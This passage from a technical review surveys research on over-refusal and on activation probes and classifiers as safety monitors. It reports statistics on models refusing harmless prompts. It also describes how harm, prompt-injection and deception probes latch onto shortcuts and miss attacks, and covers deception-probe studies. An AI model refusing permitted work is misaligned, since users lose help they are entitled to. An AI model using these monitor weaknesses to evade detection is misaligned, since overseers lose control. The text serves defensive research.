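K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ

Lu and colleagues measured the overall size of K with 25 prompts of each kind. It was high between harmful prompts and look-alikes, and standard safety training hardly changed it. So the model kept treating the two as closely related even while it learned to refuse the harmful prompts.

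The size of K shows how strongly two prompts affect each other, but not in which direction. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, supply the direction. For a look-alike, they define a margin m as the log probability of a refusal minus that of the correct answer. A step on harmful examples with average gradient ḡ changes the margin by about

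Δm ≈ η·(g_refuse − g_answer)·ḡ

where g_refuse and g_answer are the gradients of the training loss for refusing and for answering the look-alike. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ḡ was more similar to g_refuse than to g_answer. Training on harmful examples therefore tends to push look-alikes towards refusal even when every label in the dataset is correct, and the harmless examples have to push back.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before ordinary safety training. It uses 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts from another dataset. Circle loss pulls together the activations for prompts of the same kind and pushes the two kinds apart, pushing harder on pairs that are difficult to separate. Its form is similar to that of Qiu and Li's contrastive loss. Lu and colleagues apply it at a middle layer, 13 or 15 depending on the model, and freeze all later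 layers.

They justify working on activations with a bound. With h(x) for the activations at that layer, Q for a fixed weighting matrix and c for a constant,

‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c·h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + a small error

Pushing the activations apart lowers the right-hand side. Lowering this upper bound does not prove that K shrinks, but the researchers measured K afterwards and found that its value between harmful prompts and look-alikes had dropped substantially. Those look-alikes came from XSTest, whose safe prompts were used in the contrastive training stage, so the drop may be smaller for new prompts.

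The next table gives results for three models. "Look-alikes added" means that ordinary safety training also included the same XSTest prompts as examples to answer. The averages cover four look-alike benchmarks not used in training: OR-Bench, CoCoNot, OKTest and PHTest. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model and training | OR-Bench answered | Average answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts | MMLU |
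|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, standard | 72% | 78% | 72% | 59% |
| Look-alikes added | 69% | 78% | 77% | 59% |
| Contrastive refinement | 83% | 88% | 81% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 34% | 72% | 95% | 71% |
| Look-alikes added | 53% | 78% | 95% | 72% |
| Contrastive refinement | 71% | 88% | 94% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 59% | 82% | 93% | 61% |
| Look-alikes added | 59% | 82% | 91% | 60% |
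| Contrastive refinement | 85% | 92% | 91% | 59% |

Contrastive refinement reduced over-refusal in all three models with little or no loss of safety. The models answered 93% to 98% of the safe prompts in XSTest, but they had trained on those prompts.

General ability fell a little. Llama-3-8B lost six percentage points on one question-answering test and five on another, though Qwen2.5-7B gained on some tests. A language model rated the refined version's responses better than the standard-trained version's 52% of the time for the smallest model and 46% for the other two.

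The "look-alikes added" rows are the most useful comparison, because they show that the same 250 prompts helped much less when used as ordinary training examples. But those prompts made up only about 1% of that training mixture, while the contrastive stage went through them two or three times and balanced them against the harmful prompts, so some of the gain may come from this extra weight rather than the contrastive loss. The harmful prompts and look-alikes also came from different sources and were not matched, so the stage could partly have taught the models to recognise XSTest's style. The gains on four other benchmarks make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect.

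Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, combines a contrastive loss with a change to the gradients. It finds the few directions in which the harmful examples' gradients concentrate and removes those directions from the look-alikes' gradients, so teaching the model to answer a look-alike no longer moves it along the main refusal directions. The harmful examples' gradients are unchanged, so training on them still affects how the model responds to look-alikes. Chen and colleagues report relative improvements over the second-best method of up to 14% for over-refusal and 1.2% for safety.

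### Boundary pairs within one topic

López-Ávila and colleagues want a model that refuses to write targeted propaganda but still answers factual questions about the same election. To teach this distinction, they generate a harmful paraphrase and a benign counterpart from each harmful training prompt. The two prompts cover the same subject but differ in what the user wants.

The method is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own responses. For harmful prompts, the researchers instruct the model to refuse, keep the responses that a separate classifier confirms as refusals, and train the model on them without the instruction. For harmless prompts, the training loss penalises any departure from the original model's output probabilities, so that the model keeps responding to them as it did before.

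The researchers tested the model on 1,539 new pairs. Adding about 5,000 benign counterparts to the training data cut refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also cut refusals of the harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model made about 443 fewer false refusals and missed 64 more harmful requests. An operator who considers a miss seven times as bad as a false refusal would see almost no net benefit on these pairs.

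The same generator produced the training and test pairs, so the model may score better on the test by learning patterns specific to that generator. The extra examples also increased the total amount of harmless data, which could explain part of the gain even if they had not been matched to harmful examples.

Over-refusal also depends on who writes the harmless answers used in training. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with the model's own checked answers to nearly the same prompts, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, though unsafe responses rose modestly. Better prompts are therefore only one way to reduce over-refusal, and comparisons between datasets can mislead if their answers come from different models.

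### Harmless prompts with reasoned answers

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 16,000 alarming but harmless prompts in 44 categories. They started from the people, objects and concepts in known toxic prompts. One language model wrote a harmless prompt using them, a second judged whether it was safe, and the first used that feedback to make its next prompt more alarming. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a final check confirmed that it was harmless. People then checked the 1,100 prompts in the test set.

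When the set was new, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the test prompts. Larger models did not consistently comply more often, since Llama-3.2-1B complied with 78% of the prompts and the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 with 56%.

Each training answer names the safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one and ends with a note of caution. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five small models on 1,300 such examples and 12,000 general ones. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 57% to 99% on FalseReject's test set and from 45% to 65% on OR-Bench's hard prompts, with no loss of safety. The smaller gain on OR-Bench is the better estimate of how much the training helps on other prompts.

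FalseReject also has a second version of its data, for models that reason at length before answering. Llama-3-8B trained only on general reasoning examples gave safe responses to 17% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. Adding examples from FalseReject raised this to 100%, even though all of their prompts were harmless. The reasoning in the answers evidently taught the model to look for unsafe readings of a prompt, which plain answers to harmless prompts would be unlikely to do.

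However, the scoring favours this style of answer, because Zhang and colleagues count "safe partial compliance" as a success on harmful and harmless prompts alike. A model that gave every prompt a cautious, partly helpful answer would score 100% on both kinds of prompt without telling them apart. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the models stopped refusing harmless prompts outright, but not how often they answered those prompts fully.

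### Leaving out the stock refusal sentence

The wording of refusals may also cause over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the same 256 harmful prompts and 1,024 general examples throughout but varied the responses to the harmful prompts. The usual response opens with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives a reason. The rationale-only version omits the stock sentence.

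| Model and response type | XSTest safe prompts answered | OKTest answered | AdvBench complied with | MaliciousInstruct complied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentence and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, sentence and reason | 49% | 55% | 1% | 0% |
| Reason only | 75% | 77% | 4% | 6% |
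| Reason that names the request | 83% | 85% | 6% | 8% |

The last two columns show harmful requests, so lower is better. Removing one sentence greatly reduced over-refusal, even with no harmless look-alikes in the training data. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly. The rationale-only models did about as well as the others on four jailbreak benchmarks. Average general ability also changed little, though Llama's MMLU score fell by almost six percentage points and Mistral's rose by four.

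Kim and Kim's control experiments suggest that the repetition is a main cause. When they opened every reason with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, Llama still answered only 44% of XSTest's safe prompts. Using fifteen differently worded refusals raised this to 55%, still well below 71%. In another test, they added the stock sentence only to responses to prompts containing a chosen word, about 51 responses. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, down from 88%. Its answer rate didn't change for prompts containing "drug" or "steal" and fell by only two percentage points for "kill", but it fell from 60% to 42% for "money".

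This fits the gradient explanation. If the response to every harmful prompt starts with the same words, training pushes the model toward the same first token each time, and these updates add up. The model then learns to associate that opening with any feature the harmful prompts share, such as an alarming word. Reasons that begin differently weaken this association because no single opening follows every harmful prompt. Kim and Kim did not measure gradients, so this link is plausible but untested.

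Rationale-only training is an alternative to pairing that changes the response but not the contrast between prompts. We can't tell from the published results which works better, because the experiments differed. Kim and Kim used training data with 20% harmful examples, compared with about 5% in Lu and colleagues' experiments, and Kim and Kim's judge also counted partial refusals as failures. A developer could use both methods, and testing with and without each would show whether they correct the same errors. A content classifier is usually trained to output a single fixed label, so the equivalent would be to train it to write a specific reason first.

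### How to judge a pair

A benign counterpart is useful only if the model might wrongly refuse it. When Dherin and colleagues expanded JailbreakBench from 100 pairs to 300 with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, they ruled out most harmless prompts with explicit protective wording, such as a request for "security measures to prevent" a crime, because models refuse these about 0% of the time. They asked for ambiguous educational or fictional requests that share sensitive words with the harmful prompt. Gemma 3 1B refused about 18% to 20% of the resulting harmless prompts, similar to its rate on the original benchmark.

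Training on easy counterparts barely changes the model. For a two-way choice between refusing and answering, the gradient of the usual training loss on a harmless prompt is proportional to the probability of refusal. A prompt that the model would refuse with probability 0.001 therefore changes the refusal score only 1/200 as much as one with probability 0.2. Easy counterparts are also poor tests, since almost every model passes them. Attackers could also copy protective wording, just as they could copy the references to laws and agencies in HaloGuard's benign prompts.

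Even the ambiguous prompts were mostly easy. Of the 300 in the full set, Gemma never refused 202, refused 42 less than half the time, and refused 56 at least half the time. Two models could therefore have similar averages but differ a lot on the difficult third. Reporting results by difficulty, as well as overall, would show that difference.

The difficulty of harmless counterparts also changes during training. Xue and colleagues' filing-cabinet request contains the words "legally and securely", and the untrained model refused only 3.6% of harmless counterparts like it. After training on harmful examples alone, the model refused all of them, so counterparts that looked too easy at the start had become the examples needed in training. Developers should therefore measure refusal rates as training proceeds and keep some easy counterparts, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse harmless requests.

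A high refusal rate can also mean that the label is wrong. For example, JailbreakBench pairs a request for ransomware with a request, labeled harmless, for a program that encrypts a user's file system. That program has legitimate uses, but an attacker could also use it. Before such a pair is added, someone who knows the subject should decide whether it would be acceptable to give a stranger a full answer to the benign prompt. If not, the prompt is a poor counterpart, even if its wording closely matches the harmful one.

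### Judging the answer instead of the request

Requests like the encryption program have no correct label, because the same words can come from a professional or a criminal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's alternative to labeling requests, which is to judge the safety of what the model writes. The paper illustrates the problem with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to refuse harmful requests, answered the version that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

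Safe-completion training first teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with

r = h·s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe policy violation earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little however safe it is. Helpfulness includes pointing the user towards a safe alternative.

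A controlled comparison tested two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained for safe completions and the other to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

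The evidence for fewer false refusals is weaker than it appears from these figures. In the automated grading of the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point, and only slightly on benign prompts. The grading scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, so adding safety advice to a refusal counts as a gain in helpfulness.

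Later work still sorts requests in some form. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and makes the refusals more constructive. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model both for exploring risky readings of a prompt in its reasoning and for reaching a safe final answer. This reduces over-refusal because the model can consider a dangerous interpretation without having to refuse.

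Safe completions do not remove the need for benign counterparts. OpenAI's policy still requires a refusal when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed, so the model must still recognise intent. The grader that produces the safety score s is itself a safety monitor, and it needs harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, such as a general account of how car thieves work to compare with usable instructions for stealing a car. Suppose the grader wrongly gives a complete and harmless chemistry answer a safety score of 0.5. With helpfulness h = 1, that answer earns a reward of 0.5, while a vaguer one with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, so the model would learn to be vague.

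A false positive is then a missing detail, which is harder to count than a refusal. In Yuan and colleagues' own example, GPT-5 withheld all the numbers when asked the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, and suggested standards, manufacturers' data and a licensed technician. That is a reasonable response to a stranger, but a licensed technician preparing a fireworks display would get the same one.

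## Fitting a probe to a model's activations

Unlike refusal training, a probe reads a model's activations without changing its weights. Kramár and colleagues recount that researchers first used probes to find out what information a model holds at each layer, and only later used them as safety monitors. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to fit a probe, so a small, perhaps carelessly chosen set of harmless examples can determine what it detects.

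### Two ways to fit the weights

A linear probe gives each input x the score

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

where h(x) is a list of activations from one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The simplest choice of w is the difference between the average activations of the harmful and benign classes:

w = μ_h − μ_b

To see what this direction measures, suppose that h(x) is a sum of four parts, c + t(x) + f(x) + i(x). Here c is the same for every input, t depends on the topic, f on the form of the wording and i on the intent. Real activations don't divide so neatly, but the algebra shows the principle. With bars for class averages,

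w = (t̄_h − t̄_b) + (f̄_h − f̄_b) + (ī_h − ī_b)

The constant c cancels, and so does anything else with the same average in both classes. If the harmful class consists of curt instructions about weapons and the benign class of chatty questions about cooking, the classes differ in topic, form and intent, and w mixes all three differences. Pairing every harmful example with a benign counterpart that has the same topic and form makes the first two differences zero, leaving only the difference in intent.

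In the earlier example with two coordinates, topic and intent, the harmful centre was (3, 1). Subtracting the centre of general traffic, (0, −1), gives w = (3, 2), and subtracting the centre of the benign counterparts, (3, −1), gives w = (0, 2). For round clouds of equal spread, the difference of means is the best possible direction, so these are also the coefficients of the two log likelihood ratios.

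Cancelling topic from w does not always remove it from the score. The topic of a new input still adds w·t(x), which is zero only if the topic and intent directions are at right angles. A whitened probe reduces this problem by using Σ⁻¹(μ_h − μ_b), where Σ is the within-class covariance. This gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

Logistic regression, the other common method, chooses w and b to minimise a loss that *Telling FIBS* (2026) writes out for its probes of false statements:

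J = (1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−y·s(x)))

The sum runs over the N training examples, and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Each training step moves w in the direction

(1/N) Σ y·σ(−y·s(x))·h(x)

If w and b start at zero, σ equals one half for every example, so with classes of equal size the first gradient step moves w along μ_h − μ_b. After that, examples that the probe already classifies correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing to the gradient, and the fit depends mostly on the difficult ones. Logistic regression can therefore learn to ignore topic, but only if the training set contains harmless examples on dangerous topics.

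### Probes that learned the form of the question

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested what probes learn from the usual training data in *False Sense of Security*. They took last-layer activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models at the last token of each prompt, and used them to train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. The harmful prompts came from public collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from general instruction and question collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections.

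The probes were much less accurate on other collections. Those trained on Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench. This is probably because AdvBench and HarmBench, like Alpaca, consist mainly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify them as harmless. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time on the familiar data, so the original test barely required a language model.

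The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless rewrites correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. Accuracy recovered when GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to change their structure too.

| Model | Harmless rewrites, structure kept | Harmless rewrites, structure changed |
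|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24% and 25% | 83% and 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% and 21% | 96% and 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26% and 37% | 100% and 100% |

The two figures in each cell are the accuracies on rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench for probes trained with Alpaca as the benign set. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, so their errors came from alarming words as well as sentence structure.

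The algebra predicts this failure when the benign reference is unmatched. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in form as well as in harm, so f̄_h − f̄_b is large and the probe's score depends partly on form. Exploratory work by Maruyama and Pace suggests the same problem. Their difference-of-means directions for BeaverTails against Alpaca already had an AUROC of about 0.9 near the start of training, before the model could have learned anything about harm.

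Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial learning is inherent to probing, since logistic regression and a small neural network failed in the same way. But all these classifiers learned from the same unmatched data. None of the experiments adds harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones to the training set, so the obvious remedy remains untested. The rewrites are also odd test cases, because GPT-4o was told to choose harmless words that sounded or looked like the harmful ones, which led to requests few real users would make, such as how to "make a bread".

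When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the same models were right at least 96% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. This suggests that the models encode the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, though the researchers did not ask them about the harmless rewrites.

### A harm direction from 200 prompts

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, April 2026) seems to contradict these results. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions in 12 small models using only 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. The best method reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. The test set included two harmful collections not used for fitting, and XSTest's 250 safe prompts as a hard-benign control.

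Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so a classifier that checks only the final punctuation mark has an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed this shortcut by deleting the marks before fitting anything. The probe took the maximum of each activation over all tokens of the prompt, at a layer chosen on validation data, whereas Wang and colleagues read one token in the last layer.

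The two studies also used different measures. AUROC depends only on the ranking of inputs, whereas Wang and colleagues counted decisions at a fixed threshold. A probe can rank nearly all of XSTest below nearly all harmful prompts and still flag most of XSTest if its threshold is too low.

The hard-benign control was not very hard, either. Averaged over the models, the direction separated harmful prompts from XSTest better than from Alpaca:

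| Harmful prompts | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

XSTest's safe prompts are mostly short questions, and the harmful prompts here are mostly instructions, so the difference in form may again have helped the probe tell them apart. The study also left out JailbreakBench's matched harmless requests.

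### Similar AUROC, different detection at 1% FPR

The plain difference of means did almost as well by AUROC, at 0.975, but it caught only 70.6% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR, nine percentage points fewer than the best method. That method starts from the difference of means and then adjusts w to maximise

U(w) = average of σ(w·(x_i − x_j))

over all pairs of a harmful example x_i and a benign example x_j. This is a smooth version of AUROC. The slope of σ is steepest where the two scores nearly tie, so the adjustment concentrates on pairs that the probe can barely separate. The difference of means uses only the class averages and takes no account of how far the highest benign scores reach into the harmful range.

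The test set had 750 harmless prompts, so the threshold for 1% FPR depends on the seven or eight that score highest. Lowering their scores changes the detection rate a lot but AUROC very little, since the part of the curve below 1% FPR accounts for at most 0.01 of the total area. In one Qwen model, the adjustment raised detection from 65% to 83% and AUROC from 0.975 to 0.988. In a Llama model whose classes were already well separated, it changed neither figure. Some of the difference is noise because there are so few prompts in the tail. The 95% interval for that Qwen model's 65% detection rate runs from 55% to 74%.

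Llorente-Saguer found the same pattern in ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.939, but it caught only 30% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR. It caught 80% to 95% when measured against Alpaca alone, and 15% to 31% against XSTest alone.

### The same kind of probe on matched pairs

In *The Entanglement Wall* (July 2026), the independent researcher Schwarz ran the test that the April study lacked. Schwarz fitted a very similar difference-of-means probe, again on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, in five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each test pair matched a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in similar wording. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand.

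The probes separated the remaining AdvBench prompts from XSTest prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.996, but their AUROC on the main set of 70 matched pairs was between 0.70 and 0.86. At a threshold that caught about 95% of AdvBench prompts, they blocked 69% to 99% of the matched harmless requests. They blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest prompts, so a team that relied on XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms.

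The harmful request scored higher than its benign counterpart in 83% to 93% of pairs. The probes' scores therefore carried some information about intent, but they differed much more between topics than within pairs, and no single threshold worked for all pairs. Even with thresholds chosen on other matched pairs, the average of the miss and false-alarm rates was 23% to 33%.

Schwarz also tried other fitting methods and other training data:

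| Fitting method and data | Harmful requests caught | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, AdvBench and Alpaca | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, same data | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Two covariance-based methods, 3,008 requests in 43 categories | 87–97% | 13–26% |

On the same unmatched data, the more flexible classifiers mostly raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful requests. The results in the last row look much better, but they come from both a different method and broader data, so they don't show which change helped. They also cover only three of the models. On the other three sets of pairs, the covariance-based methods blocked fewer harmless requests (5% to 14%) and caught 56% to 91% of the harmful ones.

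Training directly on matched pairs raised AUROC to between 0.980 and 0.995 on held-out pairs from the main set, and to between 0.93 and 0.98 on two other sets. So the activations contain enough information to separate the pairs. However, classifiers that read only the text did about as well on the main set when they also had matched labels. The harmless requests may contain giveaway words such as "analyse" or "authorised".

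### What each kind of negative removes

The most informative experiment on training data concerns prompt injections hidden in the emails, files and web pages that an AI agent reads. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) used six open models in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, messaging and travel applications. In the usual set-up, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments from the same attacked conversations. The two classes therefore differ in timing and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length separated them with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

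The researchers collected two kinds of matched negative. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They added each kind to the training data separately and kept the classifier and layer the same. The table gives the median false-positive rates for applications that the probe had seen in training. The last column covers harmless instructions meant for people instead of the agent, for example a note asking workshop participants to bring their laptops. No version of the probe had seen such instructions in training.

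| Added to the usual training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each kind of negative mainly removed the shortcut it matched. Clean data in general helped much less than clean data from the right moment, as expected from the cancellation of averages. The same additions also cut a simple text classifier's false alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4%.

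But the fix only partly worked for formats that had no look-alikes in training. In two other attack templates, the final probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices, down from 92%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar limit in text classifiers. Adding 419 hard negatives to the training data of two injection detectors eliminated false alarms on similar hand-picked prompts but not on prompts from outside sources.

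Matching also made the probe miss more attacks. In applications absent from training, at the default threshold of 0.5, the final probe flagged 6% of clean twins, against 70% for the standard probe, but it caught only 58% of plainly worded attacks, against 95%. With a threshold that flags 1% of the new application's normal traffic, the standard probe stopped 87% of successful attacks and the matched one 74%. Most clean twins already score below such a strict threshold, so it hides much of the shortcut. An operator who cares only about total false alarms may therefore gain little from matching, as in the earlier calculation with general traffic and counterparts.

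### Contrast pairs for deception and high-stakes requests

Researchers who build deception probes have used matched pairs from the start. In a common design, the model states the same fact twice, once when told to pretend to be honest and once when told to pretend to be deceptive. Subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels the effect of the fact and leaves the effect of the instruction.

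In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. The probe trained with the standard instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets. On one set of lies told under pressure it scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. It also flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company. Choosing the best instruction pair for each kind of deception raised the average to 0.797, but that choice used the test results.

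Natarajan and colleagues think these probes detect the intent to deceive. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a less favorable explanation for many of them. They had models answer factual questions as a helpful assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed the label. A separate compliance test paired correct answers that broke a formatting instruction with wrong answers that followed it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

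| Contrast in the training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Reply to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True or false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True or false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus cases where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

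Holding the prompt fixed in training protected the third probe from changes of prompt but not from the other shortcut, compliance, presumably because truthful replies in its training data also tended to be compliant. Only the last probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed themselves, had training examples in which truth and compliance conflicted. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising because its training data targeted that shortcut. Its score of 0.976 when both answers shared a prompt is better evidence, though other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of the team's tests for specific shortcuts but still scored 0.171 when both answers shared a prompt.

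A probe built from one question answered "yes" and "no" includes everything that distinguishes those two words. In larger sets of yes/no pairs, the appended word probably accounts for most of the raw difference in activations. To correct for this, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) subtracts the average "yes" activation from each "yes" example and does the same for "no". With a single pair, this would leave nothing, because each average would equal the one example it is subtracted from.

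Probes for high-stakes requests have an easier task because they don't have to judge intent. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trains them on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and combines them with monitors that use more compute. A nurse's question about a toxic dose is high-stakes, so the probe is correct to pass it on to the second monitor, which has to distinguish the nurse from a poisoner. The natural counterpart for training the probe is a low-stakes question on the same subject.

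### Probes against separate classifiers

Whether a probe is good enough also depends on the alternatives. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared several monitors for bioweapons requests at Anthropic. All were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The same family of models wrote both halves from a constitution, so differences in source were a smaller problem than with AdvBench and Alpaca.

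The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve between 0.1% and 10% FPR on a logarithmic scale, which gives low false-positive rates much more weight than ordinary AUROC does. The harmless test data included OR-Bench's alarming prompts. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a short dangerous passage gets lost in a long text. A better version scored each token and kept a running average:

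a_t = 0.5·s_t + 0.5·a_(t−1)

The highest value of a_t became the prompt's score. This probe added almost no compute and performed between two separate classifiers that used about 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer did about as well as a classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model. Using either method as the first stage before a full-size classifier cut compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. Anthropic later put a probe in the first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++.

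Every monitor was trained on the same data, so the experiment doesn't show which harmless examples work best. The attacks in the test set came from people trying to beat other systems, so the results don't show how well the probes would work against someone targeting the probes themselves.

### Collecting negatives and running controls

A team fitting a probe can begin by listing what its harmful examples have in common apart from harm. The list might include topic, vocabulary, sentence form, length, punctuation, language, jailbreak template, position in the conversation and source. For each feature, the team then collects harmless examples that share it:

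- ordinary traffic from the service that the probe will monitor;
- legitimate requests on the same topics, in the same form as the harmful ones;
- harmless content inside every attack template, rather than just the most common one;
- for conversations and agents, the same moment without the harmful step.

The harmful class should also be varied, with both plainly worded attacks and attacks written like everyday requests. Otherwise, the probe may rely on the usual formatting of attacks. As with content classifiers, both members of a pair should be in the same data split.

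| Control | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only length, punctuation and position | The two classes differ in something trivial |
| Word-count classifier on the same split | The test can be passed without the model's activations |
| Harmless rewrites that keep the harmful structure | The probe relies on sentence form |
| Harmless paraphrases with the structure changed | An improvement here confirms that form caused the false alarms |
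| Matched pairs from a new author | The probe has learned the style of its training pairs |
| Honest and deceptive answers after the same prompt | The probe detects the instruction instead of the behaviour |
| Correct answers that break an instruction | The probe mistakes disobedience for deception |
| Plainly worded attacks in a new application | The added negatives have made the probe miss real harm |

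The team should fix the threshold before running these tests and report false alarms separately for each harmless group. When a control fails, the usual remedy is to add examples of that kind to the training data and test on fresh ones. The team then needs to rerun all the other controls, because a new group of negatives can lower detection elsewhere. In Kale and Vishwanath's new applications, adding clean twins alone raised the share of successful attacks stopped from 76% to 91%, but adding both clean twins and look-alikes raised it to only 78%.

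## Using a reward model as a measure of harm

Probes and content classifiers learn from inputs labelled harmful or harmless, while a reward model usually learns from comparisons. People or AI judges pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to give that response the higher score. Developers use these scores to train chat models. A team that already has a reward model may also want to use it as a safety monitor by flagging any response that scores below a threshold, but the comparisons do not determine which score separates harmful responses from harmless ones.

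### A constant that cancels in training

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two responses a and b, it sets

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

where r is the reward and σ is the same squashing function as before. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1.5 gives about 82%. Training minimises the average of

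L = −log σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

over pairs in which people preferred a. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, this is logistic regression on reward differences. Now add a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x:

[r(x,a) + c(x)] − [r(x,b) + c(x)] = r(x,a) − r(x,b)

The constant c(x) cancels, so the loss stays the same even if c(x) differs for every prompt. The invented rewards below show how this affects a threshold.

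| Prompt | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2.0 |
| Harmful | Compliance | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Good answer | 0.3 |
| Harmless | Poor answer | −1.0 |

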